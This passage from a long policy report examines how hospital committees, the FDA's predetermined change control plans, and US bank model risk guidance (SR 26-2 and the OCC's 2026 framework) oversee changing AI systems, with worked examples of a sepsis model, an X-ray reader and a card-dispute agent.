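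It is harder to say whether this was an inherited blind spot. Outside researchers found the problem using ordinary hospital records, so a different reviewer could have caught it. The most likely inherited cause is a review trigger that treats new features from the records vendor as routine IT work. But neither the Finlayson letter nor the 24-hospital study describes how any hospital approved the model or what its reviewers asked. The Michigan committee that stopped the alerts was specifically for clinical AI, so the episode is weak evidence about how older committees behave.

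The pause in April 2020 was a limited success for local monitoring. Nurses knew whom to tell, and the committee could act within weeks. But they noticed the number of alerts, and would probably have missed the quieter change in the worked example. Researchers also showed later that the model's scores missed two-thirds of sepsis cases during a period that began 16 months before the pause.

STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that hospitals other than Michigan also turned off the alerts. Each had the authority to do so on its own wards, but its decision did not help patients at other hospitals. Stopping also gets harder once staff rely on the alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues would ideally have run both versions silently side by side, but the four health systems depended on the alerts for patient care and could not switch them off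 for a test.

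## Medical device review and planned software changes

The FDA had not reviewed the Epic Sepsis Model. When the agency reviews software as a medical device, it examines the manufacturer's evidence before the product goes on sale, and the manufacturer must seek review again before making a significant change. This gives the FDA more control over later versions than a hospital committee usually has. But the procedure suits products that seldom change, and in 2019 the FDA proposed a way to adapt it to AI.

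### Review of a fixed product

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Many devices in the lowest class and some in the middle one need no review before sale, according to *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*. For the rest, the most common route is the 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market. A low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate can go through De Novo classification. High-risk devices generally need premarket approval, the most demanding route.

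Each route ends in a decision about the version described in the submission. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the maker of a 510(k) device needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. The rule for devices with premarket approval is broader and generally covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer makes the first judgment about whether a change needs a submission, and it documents the changes that don't in its own records.

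This works reasonably well for an infusion pump whose maker redesigns the motor every few years. But AI developers routinely improve a model by retraining it, and the retrained model may give different answers about some of the same patients. Under the original rules, a manufacturer had no good way to sell a learning system. It could lock the model, but then it would give up the improvements that new data would allow, and dataset shift might make the old version worse. It could make a new submission every time it retrained the model significantly, which would take both the company and the agency a lot of time. Or it could let the model change without review, which would generally break the law and leave doctors using software that the FDA had never examined.

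### From discussion paper to statute

In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper with a possible solution. A manufacturer would describe its future changes in a predetermined change control plan (change plan) and submit it with the device. If the agency authorized both, the manufacturer could make those changes later without seeking authorization again.

The FDA authorized the first change plans as early as 2020, according to the law firm Covington's briefing *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress didn't give it explicit authority to do so until December 29, 2022, in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. Under the act, a change that would normally need a new 510(k) or a supplement to a premarket approval doesn't need one if it is consistent with an authorized plan. The FDA may also require the plan to include performance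 requirements, labelling, and a duty to notify if the device doesn't work as intended.

The FDA issued draft guidance on plans for AI devices in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. The current edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. It keeps the same three-part plan, as Ballard Spahr (2025), another law firm, explains.

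### What a change plan contains

The first part is a description of modifications. The FDA recommends that it list a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software will install the updates automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The changes must stay within the device's intended use.

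The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It also sets the pass marks for the tests in advance. If a new version fails for a reason connected with the plan, the manufacturer must record the failure and keep that version off the market. The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

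The manufacturer should compare each new version with the original device as well as with the version it replaces. Suppose a version can pass a company's test while catching one percentage point fewer cases than the last. After five updates, the device could catch five percentage points fewer cases than the one the FDA reviewed, even though every update passed. For a similar reason, the 2022 statute limits which version of a device can serve as a predicate. A company that wants to show its new device is equivalent to one with a change plan must compare it with the version the FDA authorized, before any changes under the plan.

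The manufacturer decides for itself whether an update falls inside its plan, and the FDA doesn't see the test results first. The Zurich researchers in the Reddit case also decided for themselves whether a change needed another review. But they were answering broad questions about ethics, whereas a device company has to meet numerical targets the FDA has already accepted and keep the evidence it would otherwise have submitted. If the company departs from the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order to stop its sale.

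The FDA recommends that a device's label disclose any plan for software changes, and that manufacturers tell users about each update and any effect on performance. It asks manufacturers to consider whether customers can read the new label before an update or opt out of the update, but doesn't require either. A hospital committee that approved the first version may therefore have no chance to refuse an updated one.

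### An X-ray reader, inside and outside its plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The manufacturer has validated the software only on certain X-ray machines, and its change plan covers updates to catch more misplaced tubes and work with additional machines.

The company collects new images, including some from a machine that the software didn't previously support. It sets some patients' images aside for testing and retrains the model on the others. Then it checks that the new version catches as many misplaced tubes as the plan requires, and that it performs as well on the new machine as on the old ones. If the new version passes, the company updates the label, informs its customers, files the evidence and releases it. The company doesn't need a new submission, even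 though this change would probably have required one without the plan.

Suppose the company uses the same images to train the model to detect pneumothorax, or air trapped around a lung. In the FDA's example, the new function is as accurate as the old one, but the company still needs a new submission because the plan didn't cover pneumothorax. This makes sense because missing a pneumothorax harms patients in a different way from missing a misplaced tube, and nobody at the agency has considered whether the same error rate would be acceptable for pneumothorax.

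The company probably couldn't have avoided this by listing pneumothorax in the original plan. The FDA considers most changes to what a device is for too difficult to judge in advance. Other examples in the guidance show where it draws the line:

| Change | New submission? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A skin lesion tool runs on two more smartphones | No | Their cameras meet the plan's minimum standard, and the tool passed its tests |
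| The same tool reads images from a heat-sensing camera | Yes | The plan didn't include this type of camera |
| The same tool gives its analysis directly to patients | Yes | New users bring risks that the plan didn't address |
| A ventilator tool is retrained for a planned group of patients, but the company determines the correct answers by a different method | Yes | The company didn't follow its protocol |

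The ventilator example is the most demanding. The FDA had agreed to the change, but not to the way the company ended up testing it.

Manufacturers have used change plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers used each patient's data in only one stage of training or testing, and checked that the update was no worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients. Fibresolve runs on a locked model, which doesn't change on its own, so its plan covers only updates made deliberately.

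### How many devices have plans

Most AI devices still don't have a change plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans in 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2024, or 17%. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. The FDA didn't publish its final guidance until December 2024, so the share may have risen since. A company that rarely changes its model may not need a plan, so a low share isn't necessarily a bad sign.

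It is unclear whether the FDA has authorized any device that learns continuously. The agency is willing to consider plans for automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers set firm limits on them, but all the examples in its guidance are hypothetical. Such a plan is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning", according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*.

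In September 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. That month the agency cleared chest X-ray software derived from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks. The software is reportedly one of the first of its kind (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*). But it detects and locates abnormalities such as lung nodules, so the company could test it much like older image-reading software.

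Generative AI can still reach patients without FDA authorization. The TEMPO pilot program exempts companies from the normal requirement for review before sale while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone with an AI voice agent. Other companies release products without submitting them to the agency. In 2024, Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to give users personalized wellness advice, and said it didn't need to submit the feature. General-purpose chatbots also fall outside FDA oversight, although many people ask them about their mental health.

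### Gaps in the evidence behind authorized devices

A change plan can only be as good as the original evidence, because the manufacturer measures later versions against it. The study of 2024 authorizations found that the FDA's public summaries reported patients' sex for 43% of devices and their race or ethnicity for only 15%. Companies may have given the agency more information, but a hospital reading the summary often can't tell whether the manufacturer tested the device on patients like its own, or whether a later update has become less accurate for some of them.

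Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, reviewed 22 studies of hospital AI and found inconsistencies between performance before approval and in real use. They also found that hospitals and companies did too little continuous monitoring and failed to check results for subgroups of patients. Some radiology systems did substantially worse in hospitals whose patients and data differed from those used in training. The review wasn't limited to products that the FDA had examined, and it included sepsis prediction tools. The studies were also too varied to combine into an estimate of how often authorized devices perform worse than expected.

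*From scanner to scalpel* (Saini, Jassar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes permission to sell a product from evidence that a particular hospital is ready to use it. An authorized image-reading tool may perform poorly with one hospital's scanner settings. A hospital committee that skips its own review because the FDA has cleared a tool is treating permission to sell it as proof that the hospital is ready to use it.

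### Models that are hard to describe in advance

Change plans work best for a device with a narrow task. The manufacturer of the feeding tube reader can list its X-ray machines, measure how many misplaced tubes the device catches and check that the number hasn't fallen after a change. The manufacturer of a chatbot that discusses any symptom a patient mentions has no comparable list. The FDA acknowledges in an executive summary on generative devices that these products can give different outputs for the same input and often rely on models "meant to change rapidly and often".

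Retraining can also affect parts of a model that the developer didn't mean to change. The FDA's guidance addresses this by asking companies to test the functions an update might affect as well as those it is supposed to improve. This is manageable for an image reader but much harder for a language model, as Usama and Qadir's experiments with narrow updates showed, because a company would have to guess which other functions to test.

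Device makers that rent their underlying model from a supplier can promise the FDA that they will test every new version, but they can keep that promise only if the supplier warns them of changes or lets them stay on the old version until testing is complete.

Lenz (2026), a specialist in device regulation, raises a more basic objection in *Regulating a Moving Target*. A company has to define what its product should do before it can set a pass mark, and the FDA's recent proposals for generative devices don't explain how to do this when outputs vary and the model may keep changing. Without that definition, a change plan could describe the testing in detail and still leave open what counts as passing.

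### Who watches the device after approval

Even a good change plan doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice dataset shift. The FDA wants manufacturers to monitor safety and performance as they update their devices, and a plan can list dataset shift as a reason to retrain, but the manufacturer has to detect the shift first. Measuring performance properly takes both the manufacturer's knowledge of when its software changed and the hospital's knowledge of what happened to the patients.

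Many health systems leave important decisions about validation and safety to individual institutions, according to Saini and colleagues. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but that in her experience this is "not always happening". She said academic medical centers like hers do a lot of checking themselves. Many other hospitals don't have the staff for this, as the case of the sepsis model showed.

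Health care providers are pressing the FDA to make developers responsible for generative AI medical devices. They argue that the companies that make the tools are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This is a good argument about who knows the model best, but hospitals would still have to share outcome data and report problems. Saini and colleagues suggest that hospitals set rules in advance for when to stop using a tool, return to an earlier version or test it again, and link those rules to the manufacturer's change plan where there is one.

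The rule for when a manufacturer must make a new submission is the most likely example of a gap that device review inherited. The rule predates the FDA's work on learning systems and depends on the manufacturer changing the product. The FDA therefore may not hear about a locked model that gets worse as patients or equipment change. A reviewer could catch this by regularly comparing the model's predictions with patients' outcomes. The evidence that the FDA has missed such cases is weaker, because the studies in Conteh and colleagues' review don't separate the effects of changing patients or equipment from those of poor testing before approval. By contrast, the FDA recognized the problem of frequent retraining years ago and changed its procedure.

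### The FDA's position in 2026

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. On its web page for the paper, the agency stresses that it is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. The paper leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas in it.

The main idea is to assess a generative device somewhat as medical authorities assess a doctor, through exams, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation. Lenz explains that a company would first give the device standard tests of its knowledge, analysis and safety. It would then confirm the results in a clinical setting, for example by running the device silently alongside normal care or having clinicians judge its answers. The amount of evidence required would depend on how much the device does without supervision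 and how badly a wrong answer could hurt someone.

The comparison with medical exams is a sensible reply to the objection that nobody can list everything a generative device might do, since medical schools don't test students on every possible patient either. But a supplier's update can change a device overnight, which doesn't happen to a doctor who has passed an exam, so the comparison works only if someone retests the device after important changes.

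The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Companies might repeat the standard tests periodically, ask clinicians to review samples of the device's answers and watch for declining performance. Lenz notes that the agency has offered this kind of exchange for other devices but has been reluctant to go through with it. The exchange would also be risky if responsibility for monitoring were unclear, because patients would use a product about which less was known while manufacturers and hospitals each expected the other to check it.

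The FDA would still hold device manufacturers responsible for evaluating the finished device when it is built on another company's model. It has asked for suggestions on contracts and technical controls that would help manufacturers detect and respond to a supplier's updates. It has also proposed letting suppliers describe their models to the agency in a confidential file that device companies could refer to in their submissions. This would help protect suppliers' trade secrets, but taking part would be voluntary, and a file would be of little use if it wasn't updated when the model changed.

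The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Covington warns that formal policy could still be months or years away. The FDA took more than five years to move from its 2019 discussion paper to final guidance on change plans, and it authorized the first plans long before that guidance was final. If it follows the same course with generative AI, its decisions on the first few devices will set the practical standard before it issues any guidance.

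## Bank model risk units and the 2026 exclusion of generative AI

Large banks employ their own reviewers, in model risk units, to question the models they use. These units do most of a bank's model risk management, which means listing, testing, approving and monitoring the quantitative models it relies on. Unlike most members of institutional review boards and drug committees, these reviewers can usually test a model themselves, and they expect models to get worse with age. They ought to be better prepared for AI than hospital and university committees are, but when US bank regulators rewrote the guidance for these units in April 2026, they left out generative and agentic AI.

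### How a model risk unit works

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, how much to set aside for losses and which payments look fraudulent. A faulty model can lose money or distort the accounts, and so can a good model used for the wrong purpose. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which regulators adopted in 2026, describes how banks can manage this risk.

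The unit starts with an inventory of the models the bank is using or developing. It will probably never review a system that isn't in the inventory, so review depends on whether a system meets the definition of a model.

Next, the bank ranks its models by importance, or "materiality". Materiality depends partly on exposure, meaning how much the bank's decisions rely on the model. The bank can often measure exposure by the size of the loan portfolio involved. Materiality also depends on purpose, and a model that helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement generally ranks above one that doesn't. For an unimportant model, the unit may do little more than keep it on the list and watch for signs that it is becoming important.

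Important models get a full validation, generally before the bank first uses them. The validators examine a model's design, test it and compare its results with what happened. They may then ask for changes or limit how the bank can use it. If the business urgently needs a model before validation is finished, the bank can use it under tighter limits or closer monitoring.

The standard for all this work is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to find a model's faults, the independence to report them and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. A junior analyst who finds a flaw in the head trader's favourite model and is ignored has not met this standard.

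Monitoring continues after approval, because customers, products and markets change. If a model stops performing as expected, the bank may adjust it or build a new one. Internal auditors check whether the model risk unit is doing its job. This kind of checking is routine at large banks, but many hospitals had nobody to do it for the Epic Sepsis Model.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote the original model risk guidance in April 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On April 17, 2026, all three regulators replaced it with a new text, which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) introduced as SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026),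 a bulletin issued the same day, also withdrew the OCC's handbook on the subject, its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering.

SR 26-2 defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach that applies statistical, economic, or financial theories" and produces quantitative estimates from data. The 2011 definition did not require a model to be complex. The new definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists this narrower definition among the main changes.

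Other changes give banks more freedom. The regulators expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with many complex models may need it too. SR 11-7 called for every model to be reviewed at least once a year, but the timing now depends on the model. Under the new guidance, the rigour of a validation also matters more than the validators' place in the organization. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, a consultancy's summary, calls this a more flexible approach to independence. This flexibility could help a bank whose only expert on a new technique works beside the developers, but people who share a manager and a bonus pool with the developers may be slower to find fault.

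SR 26-2 is not itself enforceable. A bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, but regulators can still act if poor control of models leads to a violation of law or to an unsafe or unsound practice. KPMG, another consultancy, reads the guidance the same way in *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026). SR 11-7 was also officially only guidance, but it carried more weight in practice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

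Footnote 3 excludes generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving." The guidance still covers other AI, so a machine-learning model that predicts defaults is treated the same as an older statistical one. For anything the guidance excludes, a bank should use its own risk management and governance practices to choose suitable controls. Banks therefore still have to govern their chatbots and agents, but they must decide for themselves how to do so and whether the model risk unit should do it.

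Some products will combine models that the guidance covers with models it excludes. Suppose a lender uses a language model to estimate applicants' incomes from their bank statements and feeds the estimates into an ordinary default model. The guidance covers the default model but not the language model, even though any error in the income estimates becomes an error in the default model's inputs. A conscientious validator could still examine the estimates, because the guidance treats the quality of a model's inputs as part of its risk.

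### Validating a credit-default model

All three parts of validation suit a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay. In a hypothetical example, a bank's model uses income, existing debts and payment history to estimate each applicant's chance of defaulting within a year.

The first part, conceptual soundness, concerns the model's design. Validators can ask why each input belongs in the model, how the developers defined a default and whether the data include a recession. If the data come only from years of rising house prices, the model has learned nothing about borrowers who owe more than their homes are worth. A machine-learning version is harder to assess because it may combine hundreds of inputs in ways that no economic theory predicts. The 2026 guidance allows for this by letting validators use interpretability measures, which estimate how each input affects the result, or compare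 the model with others.

The second part, outcomes analysis, compares predictions with what happened. Suppose the model gives 10,000 new borrowers an average default risk of 3%, which implies 300 defaults, and 360 of them default. If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation of the total is about √(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or 17. The actual total is 3.5 standard deviations above the prediction, which is very unlikely to happen by chance if the model is accurate. But in a recession many people lose their jobs at once, so defaults aren't independent, and validators would check the unemployment figures before blaming the model.

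Even here, the bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid, a problem much older than machine learning. A model that wrongly rejects good customers can therefore look excellent in the bank's records.

Ongoing monitoring, the third part, repeats these comparisons while the model is in use and checks whether new applicants still resemble the people in the original data. A quarterly report is usually enough because loans take months to go bad. The main risk is dataset shift, which such monitoring can detect well.

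### Validating an agent that handles disputes

Suppose the bank wants an AI agent to handle disputed card payments. A customer writes that she never made a $240 purchase. The agent reads her message, looks up the payment, asks the merchant for a receipt, decides whether to refund her and tells her the result. The agent runs on a language model that the bank rents from another company.

Footnote 3 excludes this agent from SR 26-2, but it might not have counted as a model anyway, because it produces refunds and letters, and both the 2011 and 2026 definitions require quantitative estimates. A lawyer could reply that a language model calculates a probability for every possible next word. The bank can still send the agent to its model risk unit, which would probably begin with its usual three parts.

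Conceptual soundness is hard to assess in a rented language model. Developers of a bank model are supposed to begin with a clear statement of purpose, but the language model was not built to settle card disputes or do any other single job. *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026) describes banks racing to understand the risks of such multi-purpose systems. No theory connects the text in the language model's training data with the right answer to a dispute. The validators can properly examine only what the bank added, such as the agent's instructions, the policies it consults, its tools and the size of refund it may approve. They should be strict about these, since a $500 limit on refunds works whether or not anybody understands the language model.

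Outcomes analysis is harder still, because the bank often has no record of the right answer. The bank's accounts show when a borrower defaults, but a customer whose valid claim the agent refuses may give up without appealing. Successful appeals reveal some mistakes, but only those affecting people with the time and confidence to appeal. A test that checks only refund decisions would also miss errors the agent makes while reaching a correct decision, such as sending the merchant the customer's home address.

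The best substitute is to have experienced staff decide a random sample of disputes without seeing the agent's answers, then compare their decisions with the agent's. This measures agreement with the staff, who also make mistakes, and it can miss rare errors. If a sample of 300 cases shows no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the number of cases). A bank with 100,000 disputes a year could then be making up to about 1,000 serious errors annually.

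Testing before launch is also harder because an agent may treat the same case differently from one run to the next. Suppose it wrongly refuses a certain kind of valid claim 5% of the time. A single test of that claim has a 5% chance of revealing the fault. Running the test 20 times raises the chance to 64%, and it takes about 60 runs to reach 95%. The default model gives the same applicant the same score every time, so one run is enough.

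Ongoing monitoring is still well defined for the agent, but a quarterly report is too slow. At 100,000 disputes a year, a fault that appears just after one report could affect 25,000 customers before the next. The bank needs to monitor the agent daily, and somebody must be able to stop it the same day. The bank also has to decide which changes require a new validation, such as rewritten instructions or a new tool for closing accounts.

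### When the bank can't see inside a vendor's model

SR 26-2 covers vendor models that are not generative or agentic, while recognizing that banks may not receive their code, data or methodology. Banks should still learn what they can about a product's design and development data, validate the product and monitor its results.

This can work for a credit score from an outside company. The bank may never see the formula, but after a year or two it can compare the scores with its own customers' defaults. Good outcomes analysis partly makes up for a weak check of the design.

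Both checks are weak for the dispute agent because the validators can't examine the language model's design and often don't know which of its decisions were right. The vendor may also replace the model without telling the bank, so a contract that fixes the version would help more than another statistical test.

Under SR 26-2, banks should consider the combined risk of all their models, including risk from shared data, assumptions or methods. This would be useful for generative AI if banks chose to apply it. If the same rented language model runs the dispute agent, the fraud desk's assistant and the customer chatbot, one bad update could affect all three at once. Separate reviews of the three products could each miss this shared risk.

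### Two readings of the exclusion

One explanation for the exclusion is that banks' existing validation methods don't fit generative AI. The American Banker article argues that applying the old framework rigidly to language models created uncertainty and slowed careful projects, so the regulators were right to remove it but wrong to put nothing in its place.

The dispute agent gives this view some support, particularly on outcomes analysis. But banks were less dismissive of the old method. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group for retail banks, told the White House science office that SR 11-7 was still an effective foundation, even for AI, and asked it to clarify how the guidance applied. Banks had paid for systems built around SR 11-7, so the group had a reason to favor it. Still, a lobby that wants less regulation would have little reason to defend a framework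 its members found unusable.

The other explanation is that the regulators were pausing until they knew enough to write specific guidance. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) interprets the regulators as saying that the technology is moving too fast for definitive guidance, and adds that banks must deal with its risks in the meantime. FINOS's *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026), an industry blog post, describes the exclusion as an opening for public comment rather than a retreat. The OCC's April bulletin supports this explanation, since the agency promised in it to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

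The footnote's wording also supports reading the exclusion as a pause. But rapid change is a weak reason to exclude a technology from guidance that consists of broad principles and isn't enforceable. Having independent experts test an important system before a bank uses it will still be sensible next year, whatever models are on sale by then. The regulators could have kept generative AI inside the guidance and admitted that some of the usual tests would need replacing. Both explanations are probably partly right, and so is the simpler one that the regulators wanted to reduce the burden on banks. Most of the other changes in SR 26-2 also reduce it.

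Regulators deliberately excluded generative AI, so the exclusion isn't a blind spot on their part. A bank could still create a blind spot by putting its dispute agent through the ordinary review process. Suppose the model risk unit reported that the agent agreed with staff in 97% of cases and approved it, without noticing that it shared customers' addresses. This blind spot could reasonably be called inherited, because the unit's habit of comparing a model's final output with a known result predates its work on agents and would explain the miss. A privacy specialist reading the agent's messages would probably have noticed the disclosures. No bank appears to have published a real case like this.

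### The request for information and the OCC's framework

The promised request for information does not appear to have been published by early December 2026, so there are no responses yet. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by CRA, a consultancy that advises banks, reports that it was still only a plan in July. The nearest thing to a response is a March 2026 letter about a different request. In it, two bank trade groups asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards, for voluntary and technology-neutral guidance on AI agents, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026).

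Meanwhile, regulators gathered information more quietly. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites a June Reuters report that examiners had begun asking about AI during routine bank examinations. The Daily Record (2026) adds that they were trying to understand how banks used the technology and were not yet prescribing anything. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. By October, regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

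Federal agencies had spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance, and in September state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite course (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat called on regulators to drop recent policies that made it harder to criticize banks, warning that these could obstruct oversight of AI risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

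On November 4, 2026, the OCC partly filled the gap without waiting for the request for information. Its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of "super intelligence", the OCC's term, following a presidential order that fall, for the technologies previously called artificial intelligence. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems because SR 26-2 already deals with the rest (OCC, 2026). The agency drafted the framework with help from AI, and a person reviewed and approved the text.

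The framework ranks systems mainly by what could go wrong and how much they can do alone, and less by how advanced they are. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may therefore rank as riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This makes more sense than a boundary based on the type of technology. SR 26-2 leaves out both systems, the first because it follows simple rules and the second because it is generative.

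Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, shows how the framework could apply to the dispute agent. Before launch, and again after any material change, such as adding a tool for closing accounts, the bank might record what the agent may do, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank would also consider whether it could reverse a bad decision, since a late refund may not help a customer who has already missed the rent.

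Next, the bank would choose how closely people should supervise the agent. With a human in the loop, an employee approves each refusal before the customer receives it. With a human on the loop, employees watch the agent at work and must be able to intervene in practice. The second arrangement is cheaper, but with 100,000 disputes a year, employees could easily end up only glancing at the agent's work.

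According to Morrison Foerster, some principles of model risk management may still be useful for these systems, but banks may need to adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work. The reasons include varying outputs, rapid change, and reliance on outside or continuously updated models. The dispute agent presents much the same difficulties. Monitoring can cover rare events that cause serious harm as well as average performance. A bank's plans for failure may even cover other people's agents, such as a customer's AI agent that files disputes for the customer.

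However, this framework is for examiners and sets no requirements for banks. Most of its suggestions are things a bank "may" do. The OCC issued it without the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, which had joined it in issuing SR 26-2. A bank with a different federal regulator might therefore face different questions about the same agent.

*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and that in September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners don't need to wait for federal rules because they already have usable tools. That seems right for governance, since an examiner doesn't need new rules to ask who can switch off an agent. It is less convincing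 for validation, because nobody has a settled way to measure whether the agent's decisions are correct.

### Canada, the United Kingdom and Singapore

CRA describes international approaches to model and AI risk as increasingly divergent. Regulators in three other countries chose not to exclude generative AI:

| Country | Document | Treatment of generative AI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | SR 26-2 | Outside | Issued April 2026; not enforceable in itself |
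| Canada | Guideline E-23 | Inside, because the definition of a model includes AI methods | Final version September 2025; takes effect May 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Supervisory Statement SS1/23 | No exclusion, and a model's output need not be a number | In force since May 2024 for banks that use approved internal models to calculate capital |
| Singapore | Guidelines on AI risk management | Inside, including AI agents | Proposed November 2025 for all financial institutions |

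The British definition makes the most difference to the dispute agent. It allows a model's output to be qualitative, so a decision to refuse a refund can count as output, and the agent has a good chance of being included in the inventory. SS1/23 also asks banks to consider applying relevant controls to important rule-based methods that aren't models, whereas SR 26-2 leaves most of them out. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority published SS1/23 in May 2023, when few banks had agents to validate, so its breadth probably reflects a general wish to avoid loopholes more than foresight about AI.

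Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, also brings AI into its existing model rules, and it gave institutions more than a year and a half to prepare. The Monetary Authority of Singapore instead proposed separate guidelines for AI. Institutions would list their AI uses, assess how much each one matters and apply controls throughout its life. Separate guidelines avoid arguments over whether an agent is a model, but a bank then has to coordinate its AI and model processes for systems that fall under both, such as the income estimator.

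The broader rules do more to bring AI systems into review than to improve how they are reviewed. A validator in London or Toronto is more likely to be given the dispute agent to review than one in New York, but will have just as much trouble finding out which refusals were wrong. It is also too early to tell whether banks that follow these rules have fewer failures with generative AI, because the rules are either new or not yet in effect. Many large banks operate in several of these countries and may well find it easier to include agents in one global inventory than to maintain a separate American definition.

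### How well validators perform

No public study appears to have measured how many faults bank validators catch or miss in generative AI. The OCC acknowledged in its May 2026 risk report that AI creates difficulties for validation, according to the law firm Goodwin's blog post *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), but that acknowledgment does not measure the problem. Consultancies publish a great deal of advice on the subject, but they also sell the services they recommend. Their summaries of SR 26-2 are more useful for explaining the text than for judging whether validation works.

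Singapore's regulator came closer in 2024, when it reviewed how selected banks managed the risks of AI models. It found practices such as AI inventories and independent validation of higher-risk systems. It was looking for good practice to share, though, and did not test whether the validators could find faults. The planted-error test that Kasneci and Kasneci suggest would suit banks well, because known faults are easy to hide in an agent's instructions or test results.

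There is better evidence about ordinary models. In January 2012 JPMorgan's model review group approved a new model for measuring the risk of a large portfolio of credit derivatives. The bank's own investigation, published a year later, found that the model ran on spreadsheets and that staff copied data into them by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the model's estimate of volatility and made the portfolio look safer than it was. The portfolio lost about $6 billion that year.

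SR 11-7 was already in force when this happened, and JPMorgan had a specialist review group with the right to demand changes. The group had noticed that the manual process was prone to error, and it approved the model on the understanding that the business would automate the process. The business never finished doing so. Hiring more AI experts would not prevent the same failure with a dispute agent. If the validators approve the agent on condition that an employee checks every refusal, someone still has to find out a few months later whether those checks are happening.

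## Corporate boards and their audit and risk committees

A bank's validators answer to its executives, and the executives answer to the board of directors. Most companies outside banking have no model risk unit, so the board may be the only body with authority over the people who decide how the company uses AI. The board can replace the chief executive, but most directors work part-time, meet less than once a month, and learn nearly everything they know about the company's AI from the managers they oversee.

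### What a board committee does

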